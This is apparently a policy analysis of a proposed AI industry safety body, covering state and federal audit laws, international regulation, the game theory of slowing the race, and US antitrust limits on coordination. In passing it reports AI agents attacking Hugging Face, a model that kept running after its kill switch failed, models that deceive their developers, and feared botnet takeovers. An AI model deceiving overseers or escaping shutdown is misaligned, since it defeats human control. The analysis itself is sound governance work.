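The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028 each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first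 violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed a framework that the company wrote itself, so a developer with vague promises could pass easily. But SAFA could use the act to make its rules enforceable, because companies must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" and can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each copied a SAFA standard into their frameworks, Illinois could fine them for breaching it. A company could later delete the standard, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

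The federal FRONTIER Act would fill the gap that Illinois leaves. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee in September. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would require an annual audit much like Illinois's. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not ask for changes first.

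The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence if it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Hadfield and Clark propose a similar solution to leniency by verifiers. However, the developer would still choose and pay the verifier, and the government would have to discover that the safeguards were inadequate.

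Under the emergency process in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could order the model's suspension. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Developers could challenge the order at a hearing and then in court. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds by any other route, which might rule out improvised measures such as the export controls used against Fable 5.

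| | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois's SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed; criteria due 2028, register 2029 | Signed; audits from 2028 | In House committee as of September 2026 |
| Must developers hire an outside checker? | No | Yes, every year | Yes; the largest also need a licensed verifier |
| Does anyone judge whether the safeguards are adequate? | Only if a developer asks | Not required | Yes, for the largest developers |
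| Largest fine for a developer | None | $3 million per violation | $1 million a day per violation; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as the fines it sets. The Illinois act counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it unless the incident met the act's separate test for models that deceive their developers. The federal bill would count any loss of control and give the company 72 hours to report it.

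None of these laws licenses SAFA to inspect its own members. California's criteria for verifiers include independence from the company they assess, and the federal bill requires independence from the whole AI industry. A body that three developers own and fund would struggle to meet either test. SAFA could still write standards for independent verifiers to apply, but its plan to approve auditors would overlap with government licensing. Its founders should probably design the approval process so that a government can take it over.

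The federal bill would also block states from imposing their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models. Its sponsors are targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The June draft would have limited the ban to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the summary of the July bill mentions no time limit. If the bill became law in July 2027, it could leave a gap in audits, because the ban could cancel the Illinois audits due from January and the first federal audits might not be due until July 2028.

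### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that month that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

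A meeting on 3 December set deadlines of the end of that month for hiring auditors and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The January date is also the target for a review by each board committee. The Standard reports that the companies also agreed to form internal teams and announce a process for their controls by the end of December. The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a sensible priority after the attacks that summer.

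No penalty has been announced for missing a deadline. The White House could criticise a company that does, or buy from its competitors, but it has not promised to do either. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly auditor, because the accord's published milestones include no criteria for who qualifies as an auditor.

From January 2027, Illinois can fine a large developer for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have its controls in place could therefore be fined up to $1 million, while one that admitted missing the deadline would not be fined. This gives the accord a little legal support beyond its own terms. SAFA could add more by defining who counts as a qualified auditor and publishing which companies had hired one.

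### Public enforcement in other countries

The European Union gives its regulator powers that SAFA will not have. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $70 billion, the maximum would be $2.1 billion, 700 times the largest single fine in Illinois.

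Europe also uses voluntary rules, in the form of a code of practice that independent experts drafted with contributions from industry, academics and campaigners. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. This arrangement deals with outsiders better than SAFA can, because companies that refuse the code must still obey the law.

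Australia's planned regulator would take a similar approach. On 10 November the government proposed six duties for frontier developers, including keeping models secure throughout development, managing serious risks and updating their practices as standards change. The Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The proposal had no draft law or starting date, so the regulator's powers cannot yet be compared with the Commission's.

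The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the OpenAI break-in. One was to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, so that their reports could not easily be used against them. Piper Alderman points out that the government did not mention such protection when it announced the new duties.

Other governments want international control. In September, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration calling for binding government oversight of frontier models to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. The declaration shows that these governments have little confidence in the companies' own arrangements, but it creates no inspectors or fines. The next month, Sean Cairncross, the White House's national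 cyber director, told a conference in Singapore that cybersecurity could not be left to slow-moving international institutions. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, so a treaty it did not join would apply to them only through their foreign sales.

The Paris call has the same weakness. BetaKit reports that the ten companies that signed it promised to give early warnings and to shut down systems that malfunction dangerously, but neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. Google didn't sign either, which is awkward for SAFA because its other two founders did. SAFA could still turn the call's promise of common technical standards into specific rules, which Google might accept more readily from a body it helped to create.

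### Does a private body delay the law?

A legislator who opposes regulation can point to SAFA and say the industry is already dealing with the problem. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled companies that restrain themselves just enough to make a campaign for stricter laws not worth the effort. As their model predicted, their data on toxic chemicals showed that companies cut emissions more where growing membership of conservation groups made regulation more likely.

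This result is less damning than it sounds, because pollution did fall and the model allows for cases in which everyone is better off without a political fight. But while people could look up a factory's emissions in a public inventory, they cannot see what an AI model does inside a company, so they may drop their demands after a reassuring announcement. The study also implies that companies may relax once the threat of regulation goes away.

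The history of safety frameworks is the best evidence on the other side. Anthropic published the first major one voluntarily in 2023, and other developers followed. The Illinois act now requires such a document and specifies many of the subjects companies already covered. Legislators could copy an existing practice, and companies could hardly claim it was impossible. A private body could likewise develop testing methods for legislators to copy, and could train auditors before 2028, when Illinois developers will suddenly need several.

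Laws are also slow to take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. Waiting for legislation before setting up shared inspections would have left the models of 2026 unchecked.

Industry practice shapes later laws. Illinois made frameworks compulsory but still lets developers decide how much to promise in them. If SAFA's first standards are weak, legislators may copy those too.

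The events of 2026 suggest that a government that already wants to regulate can use a private body's work, but that a reluctant one can use the body's existence as an excuse not to act. Illinois and California passed their laws despite years of voluntary pledges, and Australia announced its regulator after SAFA's plans had become public. The White House reportedly told companies to agree on standards before it went further, and then signed an accord that leaves them to check themselves.

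SAFA seems more likely to help than to hinder, provided that its founders do not use it to argue against stronger laws. Whether they ask Congress to keep the state audits running until federal audits have begun is a better test of this than their general support for regulation. OpenAI, for example, has endorsed the shared features of the state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but companies can support a national standard because they want one law or because they want a weaker one.

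## Whether a shared body can slow the race to release

A national standard could require every developer to test its models without slowing the race to build the next one. Since July 2026, many people in the industry have asked for a way for the companies to slow down together. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed a slowdown in September, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), the law firm Fladgate's summary of that month's news. But they did not all mean the same kind of slowdown, and a shared body could restrain its members in several ways.

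### Three kinds of restraint

The mildest rule would set a minimum amount of testing. Suppose testers need three weeks with a finished model, and the body needs their report 20 working days before release. Each model would then go on sale about seven weeks later. But the developer can train the next model in the meantime, so a company that used to release four models a year would still release four.

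Such a rule would slow progress more if developers also had to wait out the minimum period before using a model internally, because they use new models to help build the next ones. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model this way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a law that might require 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If a developer finished a new model every four months, a 75-day wait would keep its researchers on the previous model more than half the time.

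The body could also require a halt whenever a model reaches a danger threshold. This rule delays release only once a model crosses the threshold, starting with the leader's, and the delay lasts until the safeguards are good enough. If the leader is three months ahead and needs five months to build safeguards, its closest rival reaches the threshold two months before those safeguards are ready. If the leader then shares them, the two companies will release at about the same time. The leader therefore has a reason not to discover that its model is dangerous, so somebody else should run the decisive tests. The developer must also be able to stop the model. Fladgate reports that in one incident on 20 September, an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it manually.

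The most ambitious option is a pacing agreement among developers to delay or slow the training or release of more capable models. Under this option, delays accumulate from one model to the next. If every developer worked at half speed, a model that would have taken 12 months would take 24, and the next would be delayed by another year. Members would have to agree on how to measure progress, and inspectors would have to measure it inside the companies long before a release.

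As a starting point, OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers show they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour before they build more powerful ones, with common benchmarks based partly on perplexity (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and developers can compare scores if they all use the same text and divide it up in the same way. However, a developer can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity by giving it better tools or more time to think.

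OpenAI's plan would let developers go as fast as their monitoring improved, so it amounts to a series of possible halts. SAFA's reported functions cover only the mildest option, support for testing before release.

### Why a large fine may not be enough

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a well-known game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would do better if they cooperated. Some invented numbers show how this applies to two AI companies. Each can wait until a model has had proper safety work, or rush it out:

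| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | 8 for each | 1 for the company, 10 for the rival |
| **Company rushes** | 10 for the company, 1 for the rival | 4 for each |

If the rival waits, the company gets 10 by rushing and 8 by waiting. If the rival rushes, the company gets 4 by rushing and 1 by waiting. The company does better by rushing in both cases, and so does the rival, so both rush and get 4 each. If both waited, each would get 8.

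Now suppose both join a body that detects rushing with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*. A company that rushes while its rival waits can expect 10 − *pF*. Waiting is at least as good if

8 ≥ 10 − *pF*, or *pF* ≥ 2.

A penalty of 4 with a 50% chance of detection would be just enough. If inspectors caught only one case in ten, the penalty would have to be 20.

In a voluntary body, though, a member can resign instead of paying. It will do so if the penalty is greater than *V*, the value of its membership, which might include government contracts, cheaper insurance or the trust of customers. The most it can lose is therefore the smaller of *F* and *V*, and the condition becomes

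*p* × min(*F*, *V*) ≥ 2.

With *p* = 0.5 and *V* = 3, a company that rushes expects to lose at most 1.5. Rushing is then worth 8.5 and waiting 8, so the agreement fails even if the contract sets a fine of a billion. A company that resigned openly before rushing would lose the full 3 and be left with only 7, so the greater danger is a member that stays in and rushes in the hope that nobody notices.

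An outsider makes the problem worse. If the rival does not belong to the body and rushes, the member gets 1 by waiting and 4 by rushing, so the expected penalty must reach 3. The table shows how reliably the body would have to detect rushing, assuming a fine at least as large as *V*:

| Value of membership (*V*) | Detection needed if the rival waits | Detection needed if an outsider rushes |
|---|---|---|
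| 2 | 100% | Impossible |
| 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 6 | 33% | 50% |

Founders who want to slow the race should therefore focus less on the size of fines and more on inspection and the benefits of membership. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. In the example above, a team of evaluators with good access could raise the chance of detection from 50% to 67% and save the agreement without changing the penalty.

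### What the game leaves out

The companies play only once in this example, but real developers compete again with every new model. If each company waits as long as the other does, and rushes in every round after the other rushes, waiting can be the better choice even without a penalty. A company that rushes gains 2 now and loses 4 in every later round, so rushing leaves it no better off if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But the rival has to notice that the company rushed, and both have to believe that there will be a next round. A company that expects self-improving AI to give the first developer a permanent lead has less to fear from retaliation.

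The numbers also cover only the effects on the companies. An accident that mainly harms the public may barely change the numbers, and a slowdown that benefits both companies may keep a useful product from patients or small businesses. In reality, the two companies would not be equals, and they could choose how much testing to skip.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, deals with some of these omissions. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The less careful the winner was, the greater the chance of disaster. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, since a team that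 knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners.

Their model has no inspectors or penalties, so it describes the race that a safety body would be trying to change. It still suggests that SAFA should be careful about what information it shares with members. They need to know whether their rivals are following the rules, but not necessarily how good their rivals' unreleased AI models are. A pacing agreement based on common measures of progress would make it difficult to share the first without revealing the second, unless SAFA kept each company's scores confidential.

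### Who wants to slow down, and why

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their main concern was that companies may be close to automating AI research, which would affect the speed of progress in ways nobody can predict well. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it.

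Axios reports that the signatories acknowledged no company could realistically slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development. The statement is more cautious than its title suggests, because the signatories ask for the ability to slow down without specifying when to use it.

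Amodei's essay of 12 September called for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

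Amodei also explains why he did not support a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own for long, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models do show these behaviours, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His argument gives a good account of what companies could do with more time, though it depends on their using that time for safety.

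His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants legislation but, because laws are slow, also wants companies to set standards together in the meantime. SAFA would fit into the second step, where some forms of coordination would need government support to be lawful.

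The other executives endorsed different parts of this. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit embedded evaluators. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and pointed to his own proposal for a standards body. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases but leave the companies free to build ever stronger models for internal use, and the summer's worst incident happened during internal use.

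Mark Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. His view has some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the autumn when no rule required it. In the game, his argument implies that rushing alone may be worth less than 10. Suppose the risk of an accident lowers it to 7. A company that expects its rival to wait will then wait too, even without the threat of a fine. But a company that expects its rival to rush will still rush, to get 4 instead of 1. The companies would then need reassurance that their rivals are waiting more than they would need punishment, and shared inspections could provide that reassurance. So even if Zuckerberg is right about the incentives, his conclusion that the industry doesn't need to coordinate does not follow.

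Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects warnings about human extinction as unscientific and opposes new regulation. But according to Fladgate, he says that a company unable to contain its experiments should shut down. That is a stricter penalty than anyone has proposed for SAFA.

Karpf (2026), a critic of the companies, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A limit on how fast anyone may improve would tend to preserve the leader's advantage, whereas a rule that stops developers at a set level of danger would stop the leader first. If Anthropic supports only the first sort of rule, Karpf's suspicion of its motives will look better founded.

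Amodei defends Anthropic's lead by arguing that it helps the company pull others towards safer practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies that a company can set a good example from second place, so setting an example does not justify the speed.

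Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than a slowdown. Common Dreams reports that they have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. But Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

### What has happened since September

By early December, no two frontier developers had announced a pacing agreement. The companies had done more about inspection and their own schedules. Anthropic let evaluators in, postponed training its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

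The delay is small compared with the acceleration that prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company working at double speed for the rest of the year would advance about 1.8 times as far as it would have at the old rate. Much of the other research also continues during a delay to early training.

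OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. It would be their first lasting contract to do so, following a one-off exchange in 2025, but it would cover only models already on sale. The tests could find faults that the developer had missed, and the prospect of a rival publishing them might discourage a careless release. The agreement could not directly delay a release or reveal what either company was doing with its unreleased models.

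In the same month that Amodei called for more outside checks, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Fladgate describes this as the first such decision for a major model. Developers had voluntarily given the institute this access for about two years, but Anthropic could still stop when it chose. It may have had good reasons, but the episode is a warning that minimum testing rules may not hold if they are voluntary.

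The companies' November proposals were more detailed. Amodei outlined a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but said competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Both proposals would tie progress to safety instead of setting a fixed speed. Even without a pacing agreement, SAFA could work on defining the levels and deciding whether safeguards match them.

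### How much time outsiders leave

By slowing down, members of a safety body can gain only about as much time as their lead over the nearest capable outsider, unless they are willing to fall behind. Suppose they are six months ahead and drop to half speed. Their lead shrinks by half a month every month, so the outsider catches up after a year. In that year they make six months' worth of progress, so they gain six months. Stopping completely would also gain six months, but the outsider would catch up in half the time.

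This calculation assumes the outsider's speed stays the same. Developers close behind the leader often learn from its products and publications, so they may slow down too if it does. A body could also lengthen the useful time by sharing its safety methods with outsiders, who might adopt the cheap ones.

**American companies that do not join.** Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If SAFA's founders are only that far ahead of companies such as Meta and xAI, they could keep their lead through Anthropic's six-week delay but not through the extra year or two that he hopes for. Their lead may be longer. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. Both would be SAFA members, so a short gap between them matters less than their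 lead over the best company outside. SAFA's founders should publish an estimate of that lead before promising a slowdown of any particular length. Musk's support makes xAI a more plausible recruit than Meta.

A rule about access through a developer's own service does not cover copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Ansari finds that users can remove a model's built-in safeguards by retraining it, though controls outside the model, such as a cloud provider's, may survive. If a SAFA member holds back a model because it is too good at breaking into computers, the delay protects the public only until an open model can do the same. The delay is still useful if software makers use it to fix the weaknesses the model found. A halt should therefore come with a plan to warn the people who need to prepare.

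Open developers also have political support. Shortly before the staff statement, other companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. It replied that it had never advocated banning them, but warned that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts on his blog. A pacing agreement that depended on suppressing open models would face opposition from much of the industry, and the most prominent supporter of pacing says he does not want a ban.

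**Foreign developers.** Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. His estimate comes from an essay that also argues for policies to keep China behind, but it is the most recent from the head of a frontier company. The lead may be closer to six months on some tasks, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost equalled the best American models in July. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. A slowdown of a year or two would use up all of it, unless Chinese developers also slowed down or the lead grew.

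Amodei would try to widen the US lead over China. He supports restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). In his plan, these measures create the time needed for pacing. But they also make Chinese cooperation less likely. In a passage that Alberto quotes, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global governance.

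Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers and allies. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. His argument means that losing three months of a lead is not automatically worse than releasing a model three months too early, though it doesn't show that a Chinese lead would be harmless.

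Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Warnings of accidents may help both countries, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei has also suggested that global talks consider a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). SAFA could help work out how inspectors would check such a limit, but the two governments would have to agree to the limit.

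### DNA makers and their outsiders

Companies that make DNA to order have for years had the problem that some competitors stay outside their shared safety body. A customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the physical DNA, which could in principle include parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009, five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare orders with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse or investigate suspicious requests. The consortium has long claimed that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

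Screening adds expense and delay because software flags many harmless orders, which an expert then has to review. A company outside the consortium can skip this work and charge less or deliver faster. The founders felt similar pressure. In 2009, while another industry group was planning a code that relied on expert review, two future founders, DNA2.0 and Geneart, proposed a faster and cheaper automated method. After criticism, the consortium's protocol included expert review of suspicious matches. Founders of a safety body may therefore disagree about costs even before any outsider undercuts them.

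Membership does not guarantee good screening either. In 2024, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and that 36 had shipped them, including members of the consortium. The fragments were harmless as supplied, but the suppliers should have noticed them. A body that did not run such tests on its members would have little idea how often its rules failed.

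The US government tried to make screening worth more to suppliers through a 2024 framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. In the game's terms, this raised *V* without forcing anyone to join, because a supplier that refused to screen would lose a large group of customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, so suppliers could no longer be sure what the government would reward.

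DNA makers have less to gain from carelessness than AI developers do. A supplier that fills a suspicious order earns only the price of that order, while an AI developer that rushes a release can win customers who stay for years and can use the new model to build the next one. The benefits of belonging to SAFA would have to be correspondingly larger. Incomplete coverage is a problem for both industries. Even if the consortium's members do have 80% of the capacity, someone looking for a careless supplier needs to find only one in the other 20%.

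## What competition law allows

A safety body is stronger when its members lose something by leaving and can promise each other to wait, but both arrangements can raise concerns under competition law. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints.

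### How courts judge an agreement

Some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without asking what effect they had. These include deals between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output. A good motive is no defence. In 1990 the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, although many people agreed that the fees were too low. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, and individuals face up to ten years in prison.

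Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under a test called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well. Defendants win most of these cases, so the court's choice of test strongly affects the outcome.

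Suppose three developers run the same test and each learns that its new model can break into banks. If one of them decides to hold its model back, the other two can still decide for themselves whether to release theirs. If all three agree not to release before March, they give up the freedom to respond differently to the test results, and customers who want a better model can't get one from any of them until then. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, makes a similar comparison. A court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

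No American court has ruled on an agreement between AI developers to slow down their work. The closest case is from 1969, when the Justice Department sued the four main American car makers and their trade association for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The government treated that agreement as a restraint of trade, and the companies settled without admitting the allegation. AI developers would argue that their case is different because their delay would protect the public, while the car makers' delay harmed it.

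### How the Supreme Court has treated private rule-makers

**Punishing outsiders.** In the 1930s, makers of expensive dresses were losing sales to competitors who copied their designs. They agreed through the Fashion Originators' Guild not to supply any shop that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, set up tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and fined members who broke its rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the Guild. The Court described it as "in reality an extra-governmental agency" and held that the dressmakers could not band together to punish copying, even if copying was unlawful.

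SAFA would also inspect, judge and possibly fine companies, but its sanctions would fall on members that had agreed to them, while the Guild put pressure on shops and manufacturers that had not. SAFA's members would come much closer to the Guild's conduct if they agreed to deny an outsider something valuable. Google, for example, rents computing power to other AI companies. It could decide alone not to serve a careless developer, but agreeing with OpenAI and Anthropic to cut that developer off would invite a lawsuit.

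**Excluding a company without a hearing.** In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect the private telephone lines that a Texas securities dealer relied on, and refused to tell him why. The exchange argued that securities law made it responsible for policing its members' dealings. The Supreme Court ruled that this responsibility protected the exchange from antitrust law only as far as the job required, and that the job did not require disconnecting the dealer without notice, reasons or a chance to respond.

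The Court softened this approach in 1985, in a case about an office-supply cooperative that had expelled a member without a hearing. It held that expulsion is not automatically illegal, even without a hearing. Courts should first ask whether the group has market power or controls something that companies need in order to compete. This creates a problem for SAFA, because members will obey only if membership is worth a lot, but the more it is worth, the more easily an expelled developer can sue.

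In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence for restricting price competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and produce dangerous buildings. The Court said this defence rested on the view that "competition itself is unreasonable", but Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception.

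This is the hardest precedent for a pacing agreement to overcome. The best reason to slow down is that racing endangers everyone, and the engineers argued nearly the same thing. SAFA's lawyers would do better to argue that a rule helps competition, for instance because customers who cannot judge safety buy more when they trust the product. That argument works for a testing standard but is much less convincing for a general slowdown, which would mainly benefit people who may never be customers.

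Courts have occasionally been more lenient. In 1993 a federal appeals court ordered a full analysis of a financial aid agreement among MIT and the Ivy League universities, which said the agreement helped them admit poorer students. But the universities were charities, while AI developers are mostly trying to make money.

**Capturing a standard.** *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a fire-safety code that many state and local governments turned into law. A proposed change to the code would have allowed plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the private association that published the code and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that they had only been trying to influence the law, which companies may do together. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because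 the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result. It added that a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products".

The body itself can also be liable. In 1982 the Court ruled against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers after volunteers on one of its committees, including an employee of a boiler-parts company, used its name to cast doubt on the safety of a competitor's product. The society was liable even though it had not approved their plan and gained nothing from it. SAFA would run the same risk whenever a developer's employee helped interpret a standard that affects a competitor.

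### Ranking a body's activities by risk

| Activity | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Low | A technical warning lets every company fix its product and need not reveal business plans |
| Sharing incident reports | Low, if edited | A full account may disclose an unreleased model or how a company trains |
| Common tests | Low to moderate | Each developer still decides what to do, but early scores show competitors what is coming |
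| Certification | Moderate | A biased standard can keep a good product off the market |
| Expulsion | Moderate to high | It may deprive a company of something it needs in order to compete |
| Agreed release delays | High | Developers compete partly by releasing first |
| Agreed limits on training | Highest | They hold back all future products, whether or not a particular model is dangerous |

Even the legally safest activity becomes riskier if companies use it to keep a useful tool to themselves. Anthropic's Project Glasswing shares information about flaws in critical infrastructure, but its members also get exclusive access to the Mythos Preview model. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article, cites an April 2026 analysis arguing that this arrangement could breach the Sherman Act.

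Common tests carry the least antitrust risk when competitors do not see the raw results. SAFA's staff could collect the results and tell members only whether each company had met the standard. The testing agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating avoids most of that risk because it covers models already on sale.

The legal risk in certification comes from what customers and suppliers agree to do about a product that fails. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit by a gas burner maker whose product a gas association had refused to approve. The association's member utilities would not supply gas for burners without its seal of approval. To reduce this risk, SAFA could publish a failing grade and let each cloud provider and customer decide for itself how to respond.

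Some release delays would be easier to defend than others. A court would probably treat the draft standard's wait of 20 working days as part of a testing rule and weigh its effects, provided SAFA could show that reviewers need the time. A six-month wait for every model would be much harder to defend. A halt for models that cross a danger threshold falls between the two, because it targets a specific fault but could still keep a profitable product off the market for months.

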